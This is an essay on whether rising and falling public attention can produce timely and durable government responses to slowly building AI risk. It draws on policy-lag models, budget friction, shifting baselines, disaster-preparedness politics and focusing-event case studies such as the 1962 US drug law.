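# Whether public attention cycles can produce timely responses to gradually emerging AI risk

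## What is a public attention cycle, and what would make a response timely?

A public attention cycle is a pattern in which interest in a problem rises fast, stays high briefly and then falls, although most of the problem remains. The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), calling it the "issue-attention cycle". He asked how long the public stays focused on one problem, and whether that is long enough to force effective change. The same question arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the dangers that researchers expect from it would build up over years, during which public interest could rise and fall several times.

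### Downs's five stages

Downs was writing about domestic problems in the United States. He thought the stages vary in length from issue to issue but almost always come in the same order.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but most people pay it little attention. Downs wrote that conditions are usually far worse at this stage than when the public later takes an interest, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples. The second stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes people aware of the problem and frightened by it. They also become confident that society can fix it fairly soon, partly because American voters press their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution.

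This confidence fades in the third stage, as people realise that significant progress would require sacrifices as well as money. Many problems come from arrangements that benefit someone, often millions of people. Cars, for example, cause congestion and smog, but they also give their owners mobility that few would give up. The third stage blends into the fourth, in which intense interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and many get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage, with the advantage of novelty.

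The last, post-problem stage is a long limbo with occasional revivals of interest. It differs from the starting point because governments may have created agencies, programmes and policies at the peak, and Downs wrote that these "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in 1964 for its "War on Poverty". The office was still running when he wrote, but with far less money than it would have needed to cut poverty decisively. Congress replaced it in 1975 and closed the successor agency in 1981, about seventeen years after the office was set up.

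Not all problems go through the cycle, and those that do generally share three features. First, a minority (usually under 15 percent of the population, by Downs's estimate) suffers from the problem much more than most people do. Second, the suffering results from social arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. The third feature matters because, as Simonpoli (2023) explains in a student guide to the theory, Downs held that much of the public consumes news as entertainment, so a dull problem has to compete with everything else people might watch.

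### A test on federal organisations

Downs based the cycle on his own observation and did not measure it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tried to test it on US federal organisations. Peters and Hogwood used the official government manual to list the bodies created, replaced or abolished between March 1933 and July 1982, 2,071 events in all, and sorted them by policy area and decade. To measure public attention, they used 79 Gallup polls that had asked people to name the most important problem facing the country.

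Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade, and twelve of the areas also appeared in the polls. In seven of these, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public interest, in four it peaked in the following decade, and only in social welfare did it peak in the decade before. The match is looser for new organisations alone (five, four and three areas respectively). On this evidence, government activity mostly peaks with public interest or after it. But decades are too coarse to distinguish a fast response from a slow one when a danger could mature within a few years. A polling peak in 1961 and a burst of new agencies in 1969 would count as simultaneous, while peaks in 1969 and 1970 would count as a decade apart.

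Peters and Hogwood also found support for the claim that a problem gets more attention after its peak than it did before. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. That figure is less reliable than it looks, partly because the "1930s" in the data cover just under seven years and the "1970s" twelve and a half. The five areas also include education, which peaked in the 1970s by the paper's counts and so has no later period to compare, but omit housing, which peaked in the 1940s. Dividing the paper's counts by the number of years in each period gives higher activity after the peak than before it in defence, international affairs and welfare, but lower activity in housing and transportation. The lasting rise in attention that Downs described therefore seems to occur in some fields but not others.

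Much of what happened after a peak was also repair work. In commerce, replacements of existing bodies rose from 38 percent of events in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s, as the government reworked what it had set up in a hurry. Reorganisation also doesn't always mean a change of policy. The method would miss policy changes that involve no reorganisation, such as when the Army Corps of Engineers greatly altered its approach to the environment without significantly changing its structure.

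The paper's most useful point here is that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after the public realises the cost. The order matters because an agency that already exists when enthusiasm fades will survive unless someone abolishes it, while a bill still waiting for a vote fails if nobody acts.

### Concern, salience and the government agenda

"Public attention" can mean several things, which do not always rise and fall together. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about a problem. Salience is how high the problem ranks among the things people think about unprompted. The government agenda is the set of problems that officials and legislators are spending time on.

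Pollsters measure concern with closed questions, which name the problem and offer a choice of answers. For salience they use an open question, usually some version of "what is the most important problem facing the country?" American attitudes to pollution in the 1970s show that a problem can lose salience without people becoming less concerned about it. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, in the magazine *Resources*, reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the biggest problems. Over part of the same period, from 1973 to 1976, the share who called air pollution "very serious" when asked about it rose from 34 to 66 percent.

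Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, explains why the open question behaves this way. In his model each person gives every issue a weight for its importance, and also perceives a gap between what they want on that issue and what they are getting. Multiplying the two shows how important a problem the issue is to that person:

importance × gap = size of the problem

The person then names the issue with the largest product of weight and gap. Suppose someone gives pollution a weight of 0.3 and sees a gap of 5, for a product of 1.5, and gives prices a weight of 0.4 and sees a gap of 3, for a product of 1.2. They name pollution. If inflation then widens the gap on prices to 6, that product rises to 2.4 and they name prices instead, though their view of pollution hasn't changed. Wlezien's data from 1973 to 2000 fit the model in one respect: more people named the economy when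 economic indicators worsened. A fall in salience can therefore mean that a problem has eased, that people care less about it, or that something else has got worse.

Researchers also estimate salience by counting news stories. The Comparative Agendas Project, a research network that sorts political activity by topic, samples the *New York Times* index by taking the first entry on every odd-numbered page. These counts measure salience only indirectly, since they record what editors chose to print. But the *Resources* review observed that answers to open-ended questions tend to reflect whatever dominates the press and television.

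Hearings and bills are the usual evidence of the government agenda. *Congressional Hearings* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) covers every hearing in the US Congress since 1946, and a companion dataset holds more than 400,000 bills. A topic can keep legislators busy even when few people name it to pollsters as the country's most important problem. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *On the Hill in 2025* gives a count of 180 congressional hearings on climate, energy and the environment that year. In September 2026, the environment drew 1 percent of answers in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series. The advance of computers and technology, a category wider than AI, drew the same share. One weakness of hearing counts is that a hearing on how to dismantle a rule adds as much to the total as a hearing on how to write one.

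### Gradual risk

A gradual risk builds up over time, with no single point when everyone can see that it has arrived. AI risk fits this description only in part. Developers improve their systems step by step, and no single release need look like the moment a useful tool became dangerous. But the harm may come suddenly. A model slightly better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software could be the first able to bring down a network that had withstood every earlier attack. Other possible harms, such as people slowly handing over decisions they can no longer check, might stay gradual throughout.

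AI does not fit all three of Downs's features well. It clearly has the second, since the systems that create the danger also benefit their users and enrich the companies that sell them. The first, that the victims are a minority, fits badly because the most severe harms have no victims yet and could reach nearly everyone if they occurred.

The larger difference is in timing. The problems Downs described were already hurting people, and he thought the worst had often passed before the public noticed. A danger that grows with a technology's capability gets worse with each year it spends in the pre-problem stage. A late programme against poverty still helps people who are poor, but a late measure against an irreversible harm may help nobody.

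### When a response is timely

A timely response is a measure that takes effect before the harm it is meant to prevent becomes severe or irreversible. Splitting the delay into parts helps in judging whether a government can respond in time, and economists have long done this for recessions. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman (1948) divided the lag in any government action into the time it takes to recognize the need for action, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to its effects. He feared that the total lag could be long enough for a stimulus to take effect after the recovery had begun and make the swings in the economy larger.

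The same division works for a risk, with one change to the starting point. The clock starts at the first credible warning, and a response is timely if

recognition time + lawmaking time + time until the law takes effect < time to severe harm

Recognition time ends when the government accepts that it has to act, and lawmaking time ends when it adopts a binding measure. The whole left-hand side is the policy lag.

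In an invented case, researchers publish a credible warning in January 2030 that AI systems will become able to disable power grids. The first severe attack will come 84 months later, in January 2037, though nobody can know that yet. The government accepts the warning after 36 months, the legislature takes another 24 to pass a law, and companies then have 18 months to comply. The policy lag is 78 months, so the law takes effect six months before the attack.

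Small changes would make the law late. If the technology advances faster and the attack comes after 60 months, the law is 18 months late, and it would still be six months late if the legislature worked twice as fast. The law could also miss the original date if the public loses interest in 2034, while the bill is still in committee. Suppose legislators then drop the bill, interest revives some years later, and the law passes in January 2039. Lawmaking has then taken 72 months and the whole lag is 126 months, which is 42 months too long, even though nobody disputed the warning or defeated the bill in a vote.

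A surge of attention can shorten the first two terms, especially when a focusing event (a sudden, harmful event that everyone learns of at once) opens a policy window, a brief period in which a law can pass. It shortens the third much less. Friedman noted that even when a government has settled a tax change in advance, officials must still inform taxpayers, circulate new forms and give businesses time to adjust. A safety rule for AI needs similar preparation, and perhaps inspectors who know how to test the systems. Friedman's third lag was longer than the third term here because it ran until the action had its effects. A rule can be in force for some time before anyone's behaviour changes, so the inequality above, if anything, underestimates the time a response takes.

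The harder problem is that the right-hand side is a guess until the harm happens. Friedman accepted that governments could recognize a need before it arose if forecasts were accurate, but he thought forecasters' record so poor that governments should instead rely on promptly evaluating the current situation. That is sensible advice for recessions, which recur and which economies survive, but it is much less attractive when the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. A government in that position has to work with probabilities. If it estimates a one-in-four chance of severe harm within 60 months, a response with a policy lag of 78 months has at least a one-in-four chance of being late.

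### When a rule is durable

A durable rule stays in force, funded and enforced after public attention has moved on, so a law that stays on the books without money for enforcement is not durable. Durability is separate from timeliness. In the invented case, the law that takes effect in July 2036 is timely, but if the legislature cuts the inspectors' budget two years later while the systems keep improving, the law will only have postponed the danger. Another country might pass nothing until after the attack and then enforce strict rules for thirty years. Those rules would be late but durable, and they could still do a lot of good if the first attack did not destroy what they were meant to protect.

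## Why do slowly worsening problems struggle to hold attention?

Downs's second stage begins when dramatic events alarm people, and a problem that worsens in small steps may not produce such an event. Each step can be too small to justify the effort of passing a law and too familiar for anyone to remark on. Other issues compete with it for attention, and politicians may get little credit for preventing a harm because nobody sees the harm they prevented. Researchers have measured all of these obstacles, but mostly in studies of budgets, weather and disaster spending, and only occasionally in AI.

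### Friction in government

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) explains why governments ignore many warnings and then react strongly to a few. Before a legislature can act, its members have to notice the problem, gather information and bargain with each other, and a small piece of bad news rarely justifies that effort. Opponents of action can also use the legislature's rules to block it. When the news gets bad enough, though, they may join those calling for action and push for a stronger response than the news warrants.

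The model treats these costs as a threshold. Each period brings a new signal about how serious the problem is, and the government also carries a backlog of earlier signals that it did not fully answer:

pressure = new signal + backlog

response = β × pressure, if pressure is above C

response = λ × β × pressure, if it is not

C is the threshold. λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a weak signal that gets through, so 0 means gridlock and 1 means no friction at all. β scales the response up or down. Whatever the government leaves unanswered joins the next period's backlog. (Jones and Baumgartner's footnote applies β to the new signal alone, but their text adds the backlog to the signal first, and the equations above follow the text.)

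Suppose a slowly growing danger raises the yearly signal from 0.5 to 1.0 over six years, with C = 2.8, λ = 0.2 and β = 1.

| Year | New signal | Backlog | Pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The signal in year six is barely stronger than in year five, but the response is six times as large. Someone who compared the new law with that year's news would call it an overreaction, although two-thirds of it is delayed work from earlier years. The six signals add up to 4.5, and if a sudden disaster had delivered that total in the first year, the government would have responded in full at once.

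Pressure can also fall. Jones and Baumgartner allow for negative signals, which represent news that a problem seems to be passing. If year six had brought reassuring news worth −1.0, pressure would have fallen to 1.0 and the response to 0.2. This drop is harmless if the danger has passed, but if it hasn't, the government has lost most of its reason to act.

The evidence for the model comes from the distribution of yearly budget changes. If governments responded in proportion to a broad mix of indicators, these changes should form a bell curve, because the sum of many independent influences tends towards one. Jones and Baumgartner plotted the yearly percentage changes in US budget authority, by spending category and after inflation, for fiscal years 1947 to 2003. The typical programme grew by about 4 percent a year. The distribution had far more tiny and very large changes than a bell curve,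 and fewer moderate ones. Other researchers had found the same shape in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school spending.

The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few extreme values stand out. Jones and Baumgartner ran their model for a million periods with a high threshold and got a kurtosis of about 371, but the real budgets were even more extreme. They concluded that friction alone could not fully explain the data, almost certainly because the simulation left out bandwagon effects and limits on officials' attention. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) provide some separate support for friction, finding that institutions with higher decision costs had higher kurtosis within each country they examined.

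The budget data do not show which problems caused the large changes. A war can double a budget even if no neglected problem had been building up. Jones and Baumgartner argue that the effects of many kinds of outside events should average out to a bell curve of budget changes, but that holds only if the events are largely independent and none of them dominates. Wars may not meet these conditions, since a single war affects many budget lines at once. The data make it likely that governments put off acting on weak signals, but do not show how long a gradual problem usually waits for a response.

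### Shifting baselines

People judge present conditions against what they have recently got used to, so unanswered warnings may fade from their memories. In the friction model, by contrast, those warnings add to the pressure on a government to act.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how quickly people stop remarking on unusual temperatures when they recur. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They then compared places where a given temperature was new with places that had experienced it for years, adjusting for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

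People commented more on unusual temperatures, but only for a while. In cold weather, a week 3°C colder than the county's 1981–1990 average stopped drawing extra comment after more than five straight years of such weeks. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather two to eight years earlier, especially the most recent of those years. Unusual heat became unremarkable even faster, although that estimate is less precise and applies only to hot, humid conditions.

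Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting on extreme temperatures because they had adapted and no longer minded. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting. Similarly, in the American polls on pollution in the 1970s, people stopped naming the problem without becoming less concerned about it.

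The team then applied the moving baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. Warming by 2100 is very large against a fixed baseline of 1981 to 2010, but only slightly above zero against the moving one, and about 26 percent of years would seem cooler than expected. This projection assumes that people will keep judging weather by their own recent experience, and that their baseline will keep shifting at a pace estimated from less than three years of posts. It leaves out everything they might learn from scientists, journalists or a failed harvest. The five-year figure is specific to weather, and there is no reason to expect the same number for AI. But people's baseline for AI could well shift in the same way, since a capability that startled them when it first appeared can soon become an ordinary feature of a product they use every day.

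Presenting the trend differently can offset some of this. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) compared a gradual curve with a record of yes/no events in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They recount in *Informing the Boiling Frog* that the idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, where residents could no longer skate because the lake had not frozen for several winters in a row. The researchers told participants about a fictional town and showed them one of two charts, chosen at random. One gave the average temperature of each winter, and the other showed whether the local lake had frozen. The trend was equally strong in both charts.

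Participants who saw the lake chart, which showed yes/no data, thought climate change had affected the town more than those who saw temperatures did. Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake chart would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw temperatures about 61 percent of the time. The average ratings on the ten-point scale were 7.5 and 6.6, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, and a repeat with real data from five lakes gave 7.8 and 6.7. In a follow-up, 73 percent of those who saw the yes/no data perceived a sudden change in the pattern, against 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. Both charts showed a gradual trend, so the researchers call this an "illusion" of sudden change.

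The effect is moderate, and a rating of 6.6 out of 10 does not suggest that people dismiss a gradual curve. The experiments also measured people's judgements just after they saw a chart, whereas Moore and colleagues studied what happens over years. An unfrozen lake would probably seem normal too after ten winters without ice. For AI, the equivalent of the lake chart would be a record of which dangerous tasks a model can and cannot complete, rather than a score that rises slightly with every release. Such a record might help people notice a change but might not hold their interest for long.

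### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Officials who notice a growing danger may still gain little by acting early. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by comparing federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control works. Floods and storms are sudden, but preparing for them has the same political drawback as acting on a gradual risk, because the burden comes now and the benefit is a loss that somebody avoids later.

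Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by 0.77 percentage points, or about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished the project within one presidential term. Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

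Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of a dollar of preparedness spending. In their data, a 1 percent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the reduction came to $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar avoided $7.37 of damage within a single cycle. To count later cycles, they assumed 4 percent annual interest and 6 percent annual depreciation, which together divide the benefit by about 1.48 every four years. Summed over all cycles, the benefit per dollar is 7.37 ÷ 0.48, or about $15.

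Preparedness very probably paid for itself, but the $15 is a rough estimate. The standard error on the 0.105 percent is 0.042, which implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle figure. Healy and Malhotra also point out that they estimated an average, and that the next project would return somewhat less if the government had already funded the most urgent ones.

When they split relief spending by type, they found that only direct payments to individuals won votes. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, won none. The bias against preparedness may therefore be partly a bias against shared benefits in general. A rule that makes AI systems safer would face the same bias, because no voter receives a direct payment from it.

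Election results cannot show whether voters dislike prevention or just never hear about it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a survey that asked 2,932 American adults. Given a choice of priorities, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Respondents also rated a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. The governor had either raised spending on prevention or relief, using higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or declined to do so. Raising prevention spending won the governor 3.3 times as much support as raising relief spending. Before the survey mentioned either option, 30 percent of respondents brought up prevention in their own words, about as many as brought up relief (33 percent). A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds, found a similar preference.

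The two results are compatible. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done, whereas real voters find out about relief when the money arrives or reporters cover it, and may never hear about a flood wall that held. Prevention therefore has plenty of support when people are asked about it but gets little attention on election day. Officials may also misjudge their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study of state legislators, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster.

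The election data are still the better guide to what politicians gain today, since survey respondents don't have to pay the hypothetical taxes. But the surveys suggest that the incentive could change if officials publicised what they had done. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short thought a backlash unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, the project has support from both parties and officials explain that it will avert catastrophic losses. The last condition is hard to meet when the loss has no precedent.

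### Competition between issues

A gradual problem also has to compete with other events for attention. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. A related idea is that attention is limited but worry is not. COVID-19 made it possible to test both ideas because it gave much of the world a large new worry within weeks.

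In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism. This evidence favours a limit on attention over a limit on worry. A pandemic is an extreme test, though, and a smaller competing issue might displace much less attention. Lockdowns also stopped many of the marches and meetings that normally put climate change in the news, so limited attention may not explain the whole drop.

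Public support for addressing a gradual risk can survive a period of neglect, which is encouraging. But for the same reason, steady worry in the polls is weak evidence that anyone in government is working on the problem.

In a similar dispute over AI, some critics argue that warnings about AI destroying humanity distract people from harm it already does, such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments that presented the risks of AI in different ways. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems.

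So the strong form of the distraction argument, in which fear of a distant catastrophe crowds out concern about present harm, looks wrong. Hoes put it more carefully in an article by the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments measured how people responded to what they had just read, not how editors divide newspaper space or how legislators divide committee time. The COVID-19 results suggest that one AI risk would be most likely to displace another in those editorial and legislative decisions.

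### Creeping crises

Some dangers stay in public view for years without ever becoming urgent. The political scientists Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard call them "creeping crises". Their 2020 article, *Hiding in Plain Sight*, defines one as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places. Smaller events foreshadow it, the attention it gets varies, and the authorities deal with it only partly or inadequately.

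Unlike in Downs's pre-problem stage, when most people are not yet paying attention, many people in a creeping crisis may know about the danger and have seen some of the early incidents. But there is no agreed point at which the danger becomes an emergency, so officials can always put off a decision without clearly breaking a duty. Much of AI risk fits this description. Experts have publicly warned about it, and people can disagree in good faith about whether a particular incident foreshadows something worse or just reflects a faulty product.

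But the definition of a creeping crisis is a weak basis for predictions because it includes an inadequate response. A slow danger that governments handle well does not count, so any collection of creeping crises will consist of failures. To find out how often slow problems get a timely response, researchers would have to list them when the first warnings appeared and follow every one, including those that governments dealt with early and people forgot. Neither the budget data nor the experiments on perception track problems this way.

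The evidence suggests that slow problems are at a disadvantage, but it does not show that governments are bound to ignore them. Even in the friction model, a weak signal that persists can build up enough pressure to trigger a large response, although the pressure from a very weak signal levels off before reaching that threshold. Voters will also sometimes pay for protection in advance. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums on disaster prevention that US state legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums put on the ballot this way over a similar period. The 11 measures included $800 million for flood mitigation in Texas and $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey. However, some votes took place soon after a disaster, so supporters may have timed them for when the danger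 was fresh in people's minds.

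## When does an event turn attention into law?

Supporters of a measure have good reason to time a vote for the months after a disaster. The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a disaster gives people who already have an idea a short time to get it passed, but rarely produces a new one. The book drew on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy.

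### Three streams and a window

Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials can attend to only some of many conditions, and a worsening statistic, complaints about an existing programme or a disaster may draw their attention to one. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream covers elections, pressure from interest groups and what politicians believe about the national mood. A policy window is open while someone can join all three streams, which requires a problem that officials recognise, a ready proposal and politicians willing to adopt it. Kingdon called the people who try to do this "policy entrepreneurs".

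Some policy windows open on schedule, such as when a new government takes office, and others open without warning. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which draws on a summary of Kingdon's book, a window can close because people think that someone has fixed the problem or that nothing will come of the debate, because the crisis passes, because a key official leaves, or because no single proposal wins out. Advocates therefore have to draft proposals in advance. If officials start work only after a crisis, their attention may shift to another problem before they have a bill.

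Opponents also know that the window is short. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that they can try to slow the debate until alarm gives way to talk of costs, Downs's third stage. An industry that cannot defend the existing rules in the month after a disaster may only need to delay new ones for a year.

### Which disasters move the agenda

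Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to cover crises, symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland narrowed it to sudden, relatively rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The harm must fall, or be likely to fall, on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until its aftermath.

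In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured how much the agenda grew after each event and related that growth to the damage, deaths and number of people affected. He also studied who testified to Congress and what they talked about.

Earthquakes and hurricanes led to different debates. According to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the book, witnesses who testified about a specific earthquake or hurricane mainly discussed disaster relief. When they had no specific event in mind, hurricane witnesses still discussed relief, but earthquake witnesses discussed a federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. Congress created that programme in 1977, partly because of earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and California in 1971, but did not create a counterpart for windstorms until 2004. Earthquake experts therefore had a policy to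 defend and improve whenever a new earthquake drew attention.

Press coverage of hurricanes and earthquakes also differed. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland sorted *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002. Of 376 stories on hurricanes, 363 (97 percent) were about an actual storm, but only 135 of 345 stories on earthquakes (39 percent) were about an actual earthquake. About 15 percent of the earthquake stories discussed future threats, while so few hurricane stories did that he created no category for them. Coverage between disasters gives experts a chance to make their case before the next one.

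The comparison of oil spills and nuclear accidents shows how much an event's effect on law depends on what people can see. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of oil. Environmental groups testified more often than before and referred to the spill by name, while oil companies testified less often and preferred to discuss spills in general. Pictures of oiled birds in a wilderness made the accident very hard to defend, and in 1990 Congress ended a long deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act.

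By contrast, the nuclear industry was keen to testify after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident had done no visible damage and apparently killed nobody, so the industry could argue that its backup systems had worked. Congress had also replaced the old nuclear regulator several years earlier, which left less to change after the accident.

Gradual risks seldom supply an event of this kind, but there are partial substitutes. A discovery can provide the shock, as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole did in 1985. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) add that rapidly worsening statistics can work like a sudden event, as they did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. They also cite research in which policy windows tended to open after repeated experience of a problem rather than a single event. This fits Kingdon's interviews, in which transport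 experts mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after two dramatic crashes within months of each other.

### The drug law of 1962

The US drug law of 1962 is an example of an event saving an existing bill. Under a 1938 law, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

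The proposal came first. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug prices. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann recounts that a former drug company executive caused a stir by remarking that some products didn't work. Kefauver's 1961 bill covered drug testing as well as prices. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of his own party opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

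Meanwhile, thalidomide, a sedative that many women abroad took for morning sickness, was causing severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Doctors in Germany and Australia independently identified the cause in late 1961, and the German manufacturer withdrew the drug. In the United States, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had been refusing to approve it since 1960 because the evidence submitted for it was poor. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen affected children in Europe, described the disaster to Congress in 1962. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but no wider coverage followed.

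Kefauver and his staff then leaked Kelsey's part in it to the *Washington Post*, which ran the story on its front page on 15 July 1962. Capital & Main reports that the headline called her the "Heroine of FDA". Newspapers everywhere picked up the story. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that they might have the drug at home, because its maker had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for trials. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

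Before the bill passed, FDA staff drafted provisions to prevent another thalidomide, and Congress removed the price controls, although prices were why Kefauver had started work on the bill. The law required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked. It also ended automatic approval, required researchers to get informed consent from most people in drug trials, and let the FDA set manufacturing standards and control prescription drug advertising. Much of this had little to do with thalidomide, an effective sedative that the FDA had kept off the market under the old law.

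TIME's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law's passage to national shock, not Kefauver's three-year investigation. Shock probably did secure the vote, but the investigation explains much of the law's content. Without it, Congress might have passed a much narrower law, such as one limiting the distribution of unapproved drugs.

Kefauver also did a lot to create the event. The *Post* published its story more than seven months after thalidomide was withdrawn in Germany, and the FDA eventually linked only 17 births in the United States to the drug. Thalidomide became a focusing event for Americans when Kefauver, whose bill had stalled, gave a reporter a story about a near miss. This is encouraging for people worried about a gradual risk, because evidence that has been available for months can still draw sudden attention.

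The law passed quickly, but part of it took more than two decades to carry out. It took effect in February 1963, as Tantibanchachai notes in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and required a review of whether drugs approved since 1938 worked. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* dates the start of that review to 1966, and the agency had completed 98 percent of it by 1984, 22 years after the vote.

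### Why some shocking events produce no law

The drug law and the Oil Pollution Act each built on an existing proposal and had organised advocates. The event behind each law also involved a company that people could hold responsible and victims they could picture. School shootings in the United States show that attention can fail to produce law when some of these conditions are missing, and that meeting them may not be enough.

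Birkland and his colleague Regina Lawrence found that after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, journalists and members of Congress variously blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and underfunded violence prevention. Congress did not tighten gun laws. It settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were within its powers and which few people opposed. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues, advocates may flood the debate with their own account of the problem to leave less room for others.

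The shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012 is a harder test. A gunman killed 20 children and six adults. President Obama and gun-control groups campaigned for a Senate proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers. In April 2013 it won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents objected that the checks would not have stopped the gunman, whose mother had bought the guns legally. But in 1962 Congress had responded to a dangerous drug by requiring proof that drugs work, even though that remedy was also only loosely connected to the event.

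The two cases differed most in their opposition. The leading drug companies could accept the 1962 law because Congress had dropped the price controls and, as TIME observed, their standards were already high. Opponents of gun control had no similar reason to give way, and the Senate's rules let a minority block the proposal. So a further condition is that opponents either accept the law or are too few to stop it. AI incidents may also lack a clearly responsible party, since the developer of a model, the company that deployed it and the person who used it can each blame the others.

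### Passing a law without learning from the event

In his early work, Birkland described focusing events as prompting policymakers to find out what went wrong and fix it. He later called this account incomplete. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, using many provisions that the political right had wanted for years, and created the Department of Homeland Security the following year. The official commission on the attacks reported well after both decisions.

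DeLeo and colleagues distinguish learning whether a policy tool works (instrumental learning) from learning what the problem is and what causes it (social learning). They argue that a new law is not evidence of either, because many laws passed after disasters just put more money into existing programmes.

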